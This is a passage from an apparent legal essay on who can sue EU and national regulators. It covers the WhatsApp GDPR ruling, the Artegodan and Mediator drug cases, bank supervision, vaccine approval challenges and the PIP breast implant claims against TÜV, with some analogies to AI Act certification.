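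The position is less clear for companies that received a Board decision between December 2022 and February 2026, relied on the General Court's ruling and sued only in their national courts. They can argue that they could not "undoubtedly" have brought the kind of action that the General Court had declared inadmissible. This is a good argument, but the General Court rejected a similar one from Fininvest, reasoning that a ruling by the Court of Justice only declares what the law has always been.

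Under the AI Act, a provider might not find out in time that the Commission had instructed the notified body. The GDPR requires the Board to publish its binding decisions, but Article 75(1e) does not mention publishing instructions to notified bodies. A provider that receives a refusal would have to ask the body at once whether it made the decision itself. If the provider waited for a national court to establish this, the two months might have passed.

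### What the second lawsuit is worth

Hessel and Prgomet, two lawyers from a firm that advises companies, welcome the judgment, arguing that the alternative would have left companies bound by findings they could not themselves challenge. That is slightly overstated, since WhatsApp could always raise its objections in Ireland. But an Irish court with no doubts about the Board's decision could have rejected them without referring the question to the Court of Justice, unless it was the court of last instance. The defendant in Ireland would also have been the authority that had argued against those findings and lost, whereas in Luxembourg the Board has to defend its own decision.

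A lead authority also cannot protect the company by resisting the Board. In early 2023 the Irish authority brought three actions against the Board for ordering it to investigate further and prepare additional draft decisions. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the General Court dismissed all three and held that the Board may give a lead authority such binding instructions.

Others worry about the ruling's effect on enforcement. In the Courthouse News article *WhatsApp clears fast track to EU court*, Christopher Docksey, a former legal adviser to the Commission on data protection, said it would "judicialize the consistency mechanism", the procedure for settling disputes between authorities. Irene Kamara of Tilburg University found the ruling legally unsurprising but feared that companies acting in bad faith could swamp the Board with lawsuits.

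Delays were already long before the February 2026 ruling, which adds another stage. *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine* (Business Recorder, 2026) reported that the Irish authority had collected only €17.5 million of more than €4 billion in fines. The ruling did not cause that shortfall, because companies could already contest fines. The inquiry into WhatsApp began in December 2018, and the General Court has yet to rule on whether the Board was right. PPC Land estimates that complex data protection cases take 18 to 36 months at first instance, which would put a judgment between the summer of 2027 and early 2029. The losing side could then appeal again.

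The questions before the General Court include whether the Board could find breaches that the Irish authority thought its investigation had not covered, and whether the hashed data is personal at all. A September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice may give WhatsApp some help on the second question. In that case, the Court asked whether the particular organisation holding scrambled data could realistically identify the people behind it.

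The General Court had not set a hearing date when the Grand Chamber ruled. Particle News' *EU court lets WhatsApp contest GDPR board decision behind €225 million fine*, an aggregator's summary, reports that the Irish authority described the national proceedings as paused until the EU courts had ruled. The judgment requires such a pause. In February 2026 the law firm Wilson Sonsini counted seven pending actions by companies against the Board's decisions. One of its partners told Courthouse News that the ruling would affect cases about Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. The ruling removes the main objection to hearing such cases, but each company still has to win on the substance.

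For companies of that size, the extra cost of a case in Luxembourg is small compared with the fines, and the case gives them a direct hearing against the body that raised those fines. A smaller company has the same right but is more likely to miss the deadline or be unable to pay for lawyers in two places.

### What a complainant gains

Suppose a Hungarian woman who has never used WhatsApp complains to her national authority that the company unlawfully holds her number. The Irish authority drafts a decision in her favour, other authorities object, and the Board decides that WhatsApp did nothing wrong. The authority that received her complaint must then reject it.

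The reasoning in WhatsApp's case should help her. The Board's decision would be open to challenge whoever the applicant was, and it would concern her directly because it would prevent the Hungarian authority from upholding her complaint. She would still have to show individual concern. If the Board had ruled on her own complaint, she could argue that this set her apart from everyone else, and recital 143 expressly mentions complainants. The Grand Chamber did not have to decide the issue, because nobody disputed that WhatsApp was individually concerned.

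The actual WhatsApp inquiry would have given her much less. It was a general investigation, separate from individual complaints, and the people affected included everyone whose number was in a user's phone. None of them would easily pass the *Plaumann* test. The Board also declined to rule on whether WhatsApp had used the data without a lawful basis, so she would have had no finding to overturn and would have had to pursue her complaint with the authorities.

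The *TWD* rule could also work against her. If the Board had ruled on her complaint, the two months would run from publication on a website she probably doesn't read. Her authority has to inform her of the final decision, but she would need to realise that the attached document was a separate decision that only a court in another country can annul. If she missed the deadline, the authority could argue that she could no longer question the Board's findings in Hungary. Someone clearly not individually concerned, like the parents in the hospital example, would not face this risk.

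An annulment would also only reopen her complaint. For compensation, she could sue the company, as users in Germany have done over Meta's tracking tools, winning damages in courts in Leipzig and Berlin. If she blamed the regulators for leaving her unprotected, she could sue the Board for damages without showing individual concern. The WhatsApp ruling would make it hard for the Board to argue that the decision was the national authority's, but she would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach.

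She might also find the two courts waiting for each other, as the grain importer Becher did in 1967. After the WhatsApp ruling, the national court should wait for the EU courts if its decision depends on whether the Board's decision is valid. Under *Kampffmeyer*, the EU courts wait for the national court before they fix damages. The EU courts could break the deadlock by ruling first on whether the Board had acted unlawfully and leaving only the amount of damages until later.

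## Two appetite suppressants: one withdrawn unlawfully, one left on sale too long

Medicines are a closer match for the hospital example than privacy fines are. National experts assess the product, an EU institution often takes the decision, and a mistake can injure or kill patients. Authorities can also take a product off the market when they should not. Courts have dealt with both kinds of mistake in cases about drugs related to amphetamine. The Commission ordered one drug off the market without the power to do so, and French authorities left another on sale for more than ten years after they should have stopped it.

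### How a medicine reaches the market

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an EU agency. This central route is compulsory for some medicines, including those made by biotechnology and new drugs for cancer, diabetes and rare diseases. The agency's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) consists mostly of experts appointed by the member states, and two of them lead each assessment with help from colleagues in their national authorities. The committee gives an opinion on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise the medicine for the whole EU.

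The Commission may depart from the opinion, but it rarely does and must explain any departure. The opinion is therefore a preparatory act, and a company raises the experts' errors when it challenges the Commission's refusal before the EU courts in Luxembourg. Without redoing the science, the judges check that the committee followed its procedure and gave reasons, and that its conclusions have a comprehensible link to the evidence.

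The other route starts with a national authority, whose authorisation covers only its own country. The company can then ask other member states to recognise it. If one of them thinks the medicine may endanger public health and the states cannot agree, they refer the matter to the committee, and the Commission takes a decision they must all carry out. A state or the Commission can also refer a medicine that is already on sale. So either the national authority or the Commission may make the final decision on a nationally authorised medicine, depending on how the company got its authorisation and who has asked for a review. In an emergency, a state can suspend a medicine on its own territory while it waits for the EU decision.

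The European Parliament approved a rewrite of these laws on 25 November 2026, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European network for research on children's medicines. Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 enter into force on 23 December, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. The EMA will go from five scientific committees for human medicines to two, the CHMP and a committee that monitors the safety of medicines in use. This may make it a little easier to tell whose advice the Commission followed. Experts will still advise and the Commission will still decide, which is the feature that matters most for liability.

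### Amfepramone

Tenuate Retard is a slimming drug containing amfepramone, an appetite suppressant similar to amphetamine. Germany had authorised it under its own law, and the company Artegodan took over the product there in September 1998. The EU had already reviewed amfepramone once. In 1996 the committee, then called the CPMP, gave an opinion on it and several similar substances, and the Commission only told the member states to change some of the clinical information that accompanied the drugs.

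A member state then asked for another review. In August 1999 the committee concluded that the benefits of amfepramone did not outweigh its risks. It had no new data on how well the drug worked and thought the risks were the same as in 1996. But in 1996 it had accepted a short-term effect as proof that a slimming drug worked, and now it required a long-term effect, on the ground that doctors had come to agree that this mattered most. At least one dissenting opinion accompanied the committee's.

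On 9 March 2000 the Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the listed medicines containing amfepramone within 30 days. German medicines law obliged the national institute to comply, and the institute withdrew the authorisation on 11 April. The President of the General Court provisionally suspended the Commission's decision, which kept the drug on sale. The Court of Justice lifted the suspension in February 2002, and sales stopped in mid-March.

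In November 2002 the General Court annulled the decision as far as it concerned Artegodan, and in 2003 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. The Commission had used a power that covered authorisations granted through the EU mutual recognition procedure. Artegodan's authorisation was purely national, so Germany had the power to decide whether to withdraw it. The ban remained in place during the appeal, and Artegodan could not resume sales until mid-November 2003, 20 months after they had stopped.

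### Why the company got no damages

Artegodan asked the Commission for €1,652,926.19 in June 2004. When the Commission refused, the company sued in Luxembourg for a slightly smaller sum plus the cost of winning back its market position. The claim looked strong, because the EU's highest court had confirmed that the Commission took the company's product off the market without the power to do so.

The General Court rejected the claim in *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010). It said that a finding of illegality is not enough for damages, "however regrettable that may be". Under *Bergaderm*, the institution must have broken a rule meant to give rights to individuals. The court thought the rules on who may withdraw a medicine only divided work between the Commission and the national authorities. Artegodan relied on *Kampffmeyer*, but the court replied that the rule in that case also protected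 grain importers, because it was partly meant to encourage their trade.

On appeal, Artegodan argued that rules of this kind do protect companies when they limit an authority's power to act against them, because otherwise a company could face orders from a body with no legal basis for issuing them. It added that the rules ensure that the body with the right expertise decides, and that under German law they count as protecting the people affected. The Commission answered that the argument came from German administrative law and had no basis in EU case law. It also said it had ample expertise because it regularly decided on other medicines.

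In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the Court of Justice partly accepted Artegodan's argument and held that the General Court had been wrong to dismiss it outright. Breaking the rules on who has the power to decide can contribute to liability, but only if the same measure also breaks a substantive rule that protects the claimant. The Court took this principle from *Vreugdenhil*, which concerned the division of powers between EU institutions, and applied it to the division between the EU and the member states.

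Artegodan therefore had to show another breach, most obviously of Article 11 of a 1965 directive, which set the conditions for withdrawing a medicine. National authorities had to suspend or revoke an authorisation if the medicine proved harmful in normal use, did not work, or had a different composition from the one declared. Both courts accepted that the article protected companies as well as patients, because a company could lose its authorisation only if the authority established one of these grounds. They disagreed about whether the Commission had breached the article.

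The General Court had considered the breach settled, because its 2002 judgment had found one as an additional reason for annulling the decision. With no new data on the drug, the Commission had no discretion and had to leave the authorisation in place. *Bergaderm* suggests that simply breaking a rule may be enough in such a case. But the General Court emphasised that it is not automatically enough, and thought that an authority exercising ordinary care and diligence might have made the same mistake. Article 11 was imprecise, no earlier case had interpreted it on this point, and the Commission had to put public health first. To find the flaw in the committee's reasoning, the Commission would also have had to compare successive drafts of the scientific reports with the guidelines that the committee cited.

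This part of the judgment is lenient, given that the Commission's main job after receiving the opinion was to check whether it justified a withdrawal. Awkwardly, it also implies that the harder an expert report on a technical product is to check, the better the excuse for having accepted it. A Commission official who receives 600 pages of test results for an AI system could offer the same excuse with some justification.

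The Court of Justice instead held that the 2002 finding on Article 11 had not become final, because the 2003 appeal judgment had rested only on the lack of power. It then reconsidered the question and found no breach. Article 11 was not limited to short-term effects, so the authority could consider long-term ones if it had concrete and objective grounds for concluding that the risks outweighed the benefits. Those grounds could be new data, or a consensus among doctors about how to judge a type of drug combined with doubts about the particular drug. As evidence of such a consensus, the Court cited guidelines that the committee had approved in 1997 and several expert reports from 1999, which its adviser had listed in Bot (2011), *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission and Federal Republic of Germany*. Artegodan's claim therefore failed, and it had to pay the costs.

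The General Court treated scientific uncertainty as an excuse for a mistake, whereas the Court of Justice held that it meant the authority had made no mistake, because the authority could act on a change of medical opinion. The Court of Justice's approach gives regulators more leeway, since it applies both when courts review a decision and when a company claims damages.

Germany could lawfully have withdrawn the drug on the same evidence, but when the choice was its own, it restored the authorisation. Artegodan cited a letter, sent two months earlier in August 2003, in which the German medicines institute told the health ministry that the risks were low overall and tolerable with the warnings in the leaflet. The Commission's breach therefore probably kept the drug off the market, yet the company had no claim. Nor could it easily have sued Germany for the withdrawal, because under *Asteris*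 a national authority that merely carries out a defective EU measure is not liable for the defect.

Artegodan called this a "double penalty" because the Commission had overridden the company's commercial interests in the name of public health, and the courts then relied on public health to deny it compensation.

### Mediator

In the French case, the mistake was leaving a drug on sale too long. The pharmaceutical company Servier obtained a French authorisation for Mediator in 1974. It was approved to treat high levels of fat in the blood and to support a diet in overweight people with a mild form of diabetes, but many doctors also prescribed it simply for weight loss. The body converts its active substance, benfluorex, into several other substances, including norfenfluramine. Norfenfluramine is also the main substance the body produces from the fenfluramines, appetite suppressants that France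 restricted in 1995 and suspended in 1997 because they were dangerous.

Mediator stayed on sale until November 2009, and France withdrew the authorisation in July 2010. By then, patients had developed damaged heart valves and pulmonary arterial hypertension, a severe disease of the lung arteries. ThePrint reported that at least 500 people had died of heart valve problems.

The faults in dispute were those of French authorities acting under a national authorisation, so the French administrative courts clearly had jurisdiction over patients' claims. The proper defendant was the State, because the medicines agency took its decisions in the State's name. On 9 November 2016 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on two of these claims.

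In *N° 393902* (2016), the Conseil d'État held that the State is liable for any fault in supervising medicines, even if the fault is not serious. It based this on the nature and purpose of the authorities' powers. This threshold is much lower than the sufficiently serious breach required under EU law. The Conseil d'État has also applied it to the agency's supervision of medical devices.

The claimant, whom the court called Mme A, argued that the State was at fault from 1995, when France first restricted the fenfluramines. She had some evidence, since a regional drug-safety centre in Besançon had told a technical committee that July that benfluorex was structurally similar to appetite suppressants. The Conseil d'État did not think this was enough. Servier had presented benfluorex since the 1970s as different from the fenfluramines, the committee had learned nothing new about what happened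 to it in the body, and the authorities knew of no serious side effects. They had also begun investigating its side effects in May 1995.

The judges agreed with the lower courts that the fault began on 7 July 1999. By mid-1999, the authorities had information about side effects and about norfenfluramine levels in patients' blood after they took benfluorex. The dangers were then clear enough that failing to suspend or withdraw the drug was a fault. The Tribunal administratif de Paris, the administrative court where many of these cases started, later explained that the date was that of a national drug-safety commission meeting that discussed benfluorex.

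Because of the date the court chose, someone who took Mediator only between 1995 and 1998 has no claim against the State, even though the drug was just as dangerous then. The court judged the State's liability by what the authority knew and what a competent authority would have done about it, not by whether the drug was safe.

### The maker's share

The health minister argued that Servier's conduct should relieve the State of some or all of its liability. The Paris appeal court had rejected this argument in 2015. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Mediator le Conseil d'État exonère en partie l'État*, the appeal court's ruling would have made the State compensate patients in full and then try to recover money from Servier.

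The Conseil d'État overturned that part of the ruling. It held that the State can reduce what it owes by pointing to the faults of a private company it only supervises, but not those of a person or company that works closely with it in providing a public service. Servier was only supervised, so the Conseil d'État sent the case back to the appeal court to work out the shares of liability.

The appeal court decided in August 2017 that Servier's faults relieved the State of 70% of its liability. According to *Cour administrative d'appel de Paris, 04 août 2017, n° 16PA00157 et 16PA03634* (2017), a summary by the legal department of the Paris public hospitals (AP-HP), the court found Servier's misconduct serious and prolonged. The State's failure became worse between 1999 and 2009 as evidence of harm accumulated, but Servier's misconduct also became worse, because it refused to withdraw the drug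 while learning of new cases. The court therefore applied the same percentage to the whole period.

A patient with a loss of €100,000 could thus recover €30,000 from the State and would have to get the rest from Servier. This works when the manufacturer can pay. If it were bankrupt, the patient would lose €70,000, whereas under the 2015 ruling the State would have carried that risk.

The distinction between a partner and a supervised company would help in disputes over the AI Act's joint certificate. The Commission supervises the provider of an AI system, but the notified body tests the system on the Commission's behalf. If the EU courts reasoned as the Conseil d'État did, the provider's faults could reduce the damages the Commission owes, but the notified body's faults could not. French administrative law does not bind the EU courts, though a claimant could cite it as an example of the principles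 common to the member states' laws.

### Patients who could not prove harm

Mme A received no compensation. She had taken Mediator from 2007 to June 2009, well within the period of fault, but a medical expert found that it had not harmed her physically. The appeal court was also not satisfied that her anxiety was directly linked to the drug.

The other ruling of November 2016, *N° 393108* (2016), concerned a woman who had taken Mediator for two years and had not fallen ill. She claimed €10,000 for the fear that she would develop pulmonary arterial hypertension. The Conseil d'État accepted that the State had been at fault but required direct and certain harm. It considered the risk very low. Of 303,336 people exposed to benfluorex in 2006, 99 had been hospitalised with the condition, about 1 in 3,000. The medicines agency had also written to patients to explain the real risk. The woman relied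 on general statistics and the publicity around the scandal, and offered no evidence about her own situation.

The judges did not rule out compensation for anxiety, but they wanted support specific to the claimant, such as medical evidence. That could be a problem for people who learn that an AI system with a faulty certificate assessed them, since many could show exposure to a risk but no injury.

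Most Mediator claims have taken a different route. A 2011 law allowed patients to apply to ONIAM, the public body that compensates victims of medical accidents. A panel of experts there decides whether the drug caused their illness, and Servier is then expected to make an offer. Servier (2026) reported that patients had submitted 10,241 claims to ONIAM by 30 June 2026, of which the panel had examined 9,800. Only 1,183 patients had gone to the civil courts. Courts or legal experts had examined 993 of the civil claims and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263. In the criminal case, according to ThePrint, the Paris appeal court ordered Servier to repay €415.6 million to the social security system and to pay fines of almost €9 million. Servier said it would appeal to France's highest criminal court.

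### The bank depositors

France chose to make its State pay for ordinary faults in supervision. EU law does not generally require this, as the case of three German savers shows. Peter Paul and two others had deposits with BVH Bank in Düsseldorf, which did not belong to any deposit guarantee scheme. The German supervisor carried out several special audits of the bank in the 1990s but did not close it until November 1997, when it petitioned for the bank's bankruptcy. The savers sued Germany for their losses.

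They won part of their claim easily. An EU directive had required every member state to have a guarantee scheme covering at least 20,000 ECU per depositor by July 1995, and Germany had missed the deadline, so a court in Bonn awarded each of them that amount. They also wanted the rest of their money, arguing that a competent supervisor would have acted sooner. But under German law the banking supervisor carried out its duties only in the public interest, so it owed no duty to individual depositors. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed this.

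In *Peter Paul and Others* (2004), the Court held that the EU banking directives gave depositors no right to have the supervisor act in their interest, even though several of the directives listed the protection of depositors among their aims. The directives harmonised only what was essential for member states to recognise each other's supervision, which did not require states to compensate depositors for poor supervision. The directive on guarantee schemes was meant to protect depositors whose bank had failed, but its preamble indicated that authorities would not be liable to them once a proper scheme existed. Depositors could not rely on the *Francovich* line of cases either, because the directives gave them no right to proper supervision.

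Patients cannot assume that medicines law gives them rights just because every EU act on medicines mentions public health, since *Peter Paul* shows that a protective aim may not be enough. In Artegodan's case, the Court accepted that the rules on withdrawal give rights to companies, even though protecting companies is not their main purpose. It would be strange if patients had fewer rights under the same article, but the Court has not had to decide whether they do.

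There is a good argument for treating patients differently from the savers. EU law gave the savers a guarantee scheme in place of a claim against the supervisor. Patients have no EU compensation fund, and EU medicines law contains no statement excluding the authorities' liability to them. The AI Act has no fund for injured people either, so the man whom the stadium system wrongly matched with a banned supporter could make the same argument.

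If the argument fails, liability for national supervision depends on national law. A French patient could recover damages for an ordinary fault by the French agency, while a patient in a country with a rule like Germany's banking law might recover nothing for the same carelessness. In a joint procedure, whether a patient recovers damages could depend on which country's experts happened to do the assessment.

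### Should regulators pay?

The usual argument against liability is that it would make regulators timid. The General Court relied on this argument in Artegodan's case to explain why the EU is liable only for a sufficiently serious breach. This threshold, the court said, keeps the risk of paying damages from hindering an institution in using its powers in the general interest, while still letting victims of "flagrant and inexcusable misconduct" recover.

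In medicine, the effect of liability depends on who can sue. If companies could recover their losses whenever an authority wrongly withdrew a drug, officials might wait for more evidence while patients continued to take it. Claims by patients would instead encourage officials to withdraw drugs early and approve fewer new ones. That would also do harm, since people with serious illnesses may be willing to accept a drug with uncertain benefits. The argument against compensating companies for overcautious decisions therefore doesn't apply to compensating patients for careless approvals, although the EU courts use the same test for both.

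The General Court cited earlier judgments to support its concern, but no evidence about how officials behave. Damages come out of a public budget, not an official's salary, so the effect may be weaker than the judges assumed. It may also work through other channels, such as ministers who dislike large bills or agencies that fear bad publicity, and these exist whether or not a court can order compensation.

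Another objection is that supervisors have to serve several interests at once. In *Peter Paul*, the Court of Justice noted that member states had given this reason for excluding liability in banking. Closing a weak bank may protect future depositors but destroy the savings of current ones, and it could cause a panic that endangers other banks. Medicines authorities face a milder version of this problem, because withdrawing a drug protects some patients and deprives others of treatment.

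The strongest objection to making the State pay everything, at least in a case like Mediator, is that taxpayers would bear the cost of misconduct by a company that profits from the product and knows most about it. The French courts addressed this with the 70% reduction. Making the State pay in full and letting it recover from the manufacturer would also avoid the problem, as long as the manufacturer has money. The choice between the two solutions determines who bears the risk that it doesn't.

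On the other hand, patients cannot test a medicine themselves, and they take it partly because an authority has approved it. The authority also receives side-effect reports from many doctors, so it may see a pattern that no individual patient or doctor could. If it then does nothing, it is hard to explain to the patient why only the manufacturer should pay. The authority's liability also matters more when the manufacturer has disappeared or cannot pay, which is more likely with a small software company than with Servier.

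Another argument for compensation is based on fairness and does not depend on fault. Everyone benefits when authorities approve useful medicines before all the risks are known, but only a few people are harmed, so the public should share the cost of compensating them. Artegodan made a version of this argument, claiming that it had suffered unusual damage. The General Court replied that EU case law did not support such liability, and that in any event the risk of a withdrawal was a normal part of the pharmaceutical business. The second reason does not apply to patients, because serious illness caused by a medicine is not a normal part of being treated. Still, the fairness argument supports a compensation fund like ONIAM better than it supports lawsuits against regulators, since it applies equally when the regulator did everything right.

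Mediator is some evidence that courts can apply an ordinary fault standard without judging regulators by hindsight. The French judges found no fault in the agency's conduct in 1995, when there were warning signs but little was known, but they did find fault from 1999, when the agency had the information and did not act. They did not need a threshold of serious fault to distinguish the two periods. However, this is one scandal in one country, with a manufacturer that misled the authorities, and the distinction would be harder to make where scientists still disagreed, as they did about amfepramone.

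### Who can contest an approval

Liability arises after the harm, but people who think an approval is wrong would often prefer to stop the approval itself. The EU courts have given them little opportunity to do so.

In 2023 an applicant known only as UY asked the General Court to annul the authorisations of two Covid-19 vaccines, Moderna's Spikevax and Pfizer/BioNTech's Comirnaty, including Comirnaty's first conditional authorisation of December 2020. The court dismissed both cases on 11 December without considering whether the vaccines were safe. In *UY v Commission* (2023), on Spikevax, it held that he had no interest in bringing the case, because the authorisation allowed a company to sell a vaccine but did not oblige him to take it, and so did not change his legal position. It also held that he was not directly concerned, for similar reasons, or individually concerned, even though he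 relied on his fundamental rights. The Official Journal recorded the same outcome for Comirnaty in *UY v Commission* (2024), and UY had to pay the Commission's costs in both cases.

UY also pointed out that national courts had refused to ask the Court of Justice whether the authorisation was valid. The General Court held that this did not affect his right to sue in Luxembourg. His case shows that the preliminary reference procedure is of little help when national judges see no reason to doubt an authorisation.

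Giovanni Frajese, an Italian doctor, argued instead that the final authorisations of the same two vaccines imposed an obligation on doctors, according to *European Court Doctors' Role in COVID-19 Vaccine Administration*. SeeCheck's *The European Court Did Not Say That Doctors Who Administered Mrna Vaccines* reports that the General Court rejected this argument, finding that doctors remained free not to prescribe or administer a vaccine, and that the Court of Justice confirmed the ruling in January 2025. Citeline's *Misinformation Prompted Six Court Cases Against EU COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals In 2021* describes six earlier actions against vaccine approvals, which were also inadmissible.

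These cases failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of their arguments. Misinformation lay behind several of them, and many people will not regret the outcome, but a patient with solid evidence that a committee had overlooked deaths in a trial would fail at the same stage.

Patients who want a medicine have no more success than those who object to one. Translarna treats some young people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the muscles. The Commission gave the drug a conditional authorisation in July 2014 and renewed it every year until 2024. In June 2024 the CHMP concluded that the company had not shown that the drug worked. The Commission asked the committee to consider additional data, but the committee reached the same conclusion in October, and on 28 March 2025 the Commission refused to renew the authorisation. The next day, mothers of children with the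 disease founded an association in Parma, which sued a month later.

The General Court dismissed the case on 12 January 2026, for reasons set out in Cuatrecasas' *The GCEU denies standing to a patients' association* (2026). An association can bring such a case if a law gives it procedural rights, if its members could sue individually, or if the decision affects its own position, for example as a negotiator. This association had not existed during the procedure and had negotiated nothing. Its members were in the same position as all other parents of children with the disease, so none of them could have sued alone. Even an association that had existed during the procedure would have needed a procedural right or a negotiating role, and only the company and the Commission had taken part.

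ALTIUS's *EU General Court bars patient association from challenging medicine authorisation refusal* (2026) compares this with other cases about medicines. Companies can challenge decisions on their own products and sometimes on a competitor's. For example, Laboratoires CTRS, which held an authorisation for a rare-disease medicine, challenged the approval of a rival product that allegedly infringed its period of exclusive sales. Patients' associations may be able to join a company's case in support of one side, as one did in Advanz Pharma's case, but they depend on the company to start and continue it.

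A company losing sales may therefore be able to get a court to examine an approval, but a patient whose health is at risk cannot. The provider and perhaps its competitors would probably be the ones to challenge a joint AI certificate, and a competitor would have no reason to raise a defect that its own product shared.

### Has any patient won damages from the EU?

That leaves an action for damages as the natural remedy for someone injured by an authorised medicine, but no patient appears to have won damages from the EU over such a medicine.

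There are several likely reasons. The patient would have to show that the Commission or the EMA had seriously broken a rule meant to protect patients, and under the two Artegodan judgments the institution can argue that the science was uncertain or that a careful authority could have made the same mistake. The patient would also have to prove that the drug caused the illness, which is often the hardest part of a claim about medicines, as figures from the French civil courts suggest. The manufacturer is usually easier to sue. EU medicines law provides that an authorisation does not affect the manufacturer's liability, and under EU product liability rules the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

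The Covid-19 vaccines are a partial exception to the idea that manufacturers bear the cost. In contracts that the Commission negotiated, member states agreed to indemnify the manufacturers for damages they might owe if a vaccine proved defective. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) reported that the General Court, in a case about access to those contracts, had stated that a producer cannot limit or exclude its liability to victims. An injured person can therefore sue the manufacturer in a national court, and the State may reimburse the manufacturer without any court having to decide whether the committee or the Commission should have approved the vaccine.

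## The PIP breast implants: when a private certifier misses the fault

The women who received breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) could not sue the manufacturer, as people injured by a medicine usually can, because PIP went into liquidation two weeks after inspectors found that it had been using the wrong silicone. Thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system. No EU institution took part in the certification, but the litigation has shown in detail what a private certifier owes to people harmed by a product it approved.

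### The wrong gel

PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, and about 30,000 women in France received them. *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*, a note by London barristers at Crown Office Chambers, gives estimates of up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries, including 47,000 in the United Kingdom.

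Under the EU directive then in force, a manufacturer of high-risk devices could choose an assessment in which a notified body examined the manufacturer's quality system, its written procedures for designing, making and checking the product. The notified body did not have to test finished devices. Manufacturers also chose their own notified body, and PIP chose TÜV, which approved its quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV also had to approve the design, which it did in March 2004. The design file named a silicone gel from a single supplier, Nusil.

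From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unauthorised industrial gel. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes how PIP hid this. Employees concealed the gel when they learned that an audit was coming, and the company deleted purchases of it from the purchasing database. But nobody altered the records for the authorised Nusil gel, which showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants.

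The French health products agency, then called AFSSAPS, discovered the substitution during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. Criminal courts convicted PIP's managers of fraud and sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. The courts also found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud, as the company has stressed ever since. The civil claims concerned whether TÜV had been careless, which was possible even though PIP had deceived it.

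### An insurance policy that stopped at the border

The criminal courts ordered PIP's managers to compensate victims. The Conseil d'État (2020) described the case of one woman who was due €6,800 for distress and anxiety. PIP also had liability insurance with Allianz, which tried to have the policy declared void because PIP had lied about the gel. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a French appeal court refused. But the policy was capped at €3 million and covered only mainland France and Monaco, so the court rejected the claims of two women who had their operations in Italy and Canada.

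A German woman challenged the territorial limit before the Court of Justice in case C-581/18. She had received her implants in Germany and sued her surgeon, TÜV and Allianz there. She argued that the limit discriminated against patients in other member states, contrary to Article 18 TFEU, which prohibits discrimination based on nationality.

The Court ruled against her in June 2020. Article 18 applies only to situations that EU law governs, and no EU rule then required manufacturers of medical devices to have liability insurance. The rules on free movement did not help her either, because she had not travelled to another member state for her operation, the insurance contract was between two French companies, and the implants had crossed the border without obstacle. A woman in France could therefore claim under the policy, but a woman in Germany with implants from the same factory could not.

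For most victims outside France, TÜV was the only solvent defendant with a direct connection to the fault.

### What a notified body has to do

The leading case on the certifier's duties is *Schmitt*. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong gel. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice what the directive required of a notified body, and whether a body that failed in its duties was liable to patients.

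The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. The directive said only that a notified body "may" visit without warning. TÜV and others wanted the judges to treat all such checks as optional. The Court refused, because a body that could ignore signs of a fault could not do its job, which included withdrawing certificates it should not have issued. A notified body must be alert and act with due diligence, and if there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

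The Court found that notified bodies take part in the procedure to protect the end users of medical devices, whereas the German appeal court had thought that certification served only to get products onto the market. But the Court also relied on *Peter Paul*, the German bank depositors' case, for the point that a directive can aim to protect people without giving them a right to compensation from a careless supervisor. The medical devices directive did not mention the liability of notified bodies to patients. It did require them to have liability insurance, but the Court did not think this showed that patients must be able to sue them.

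National law therefore decides whether and when a notified body is liable, within the limits that *Brasserie du pêcheur* sets for claims against a member state. The barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Defective medical devices*, read the judgment as leaving it to national courts whether patients can sue the body directly. Ireland, worried that the Court would rule the other way, had asked it to limit the temporal effect of its ruling.

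### Why German women lost

The German appeal court had rejected Schmitt's claim for two main reasons. The contract between PIP and TÜV was private and did not include her, and TÜV had done enough by making regular announced visits, since nothing had aroused suspicion. *Schmitt* undermined the court's view of what certification was for, but not its finding that TÜV had no grounds for suspicion. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed her case on the basis of that finding on 22 June 2017.

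The Federal Court of Justice later interpreted the law more generously. In February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer that had paid to have PIP implants removed, it held that the German certification rules protect patients, so a notified body that breaks them can be liable in tort. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg.

This did not lead to any payments. TÜV Rheinland's press release *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that German courts dismissed claims against the company in more than 240 decisions, the last of which became final in 2023. Courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

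### Why many French women won

A group of foreign distributors began the French litigation, and about 1,600 women joined them. According to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*, the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay them €53 million in 2013. TÜV had already paid €5.8 million when the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in July 2015, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women would have to pay the money back. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling and sent the case to Paris.

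The Paris appeal court found TÜV liable in May 2021, but only for the period from 1 September 2006 to 6 April 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that, as a result, the claims of several hundred of the roughly 2,500 women in the case failed.

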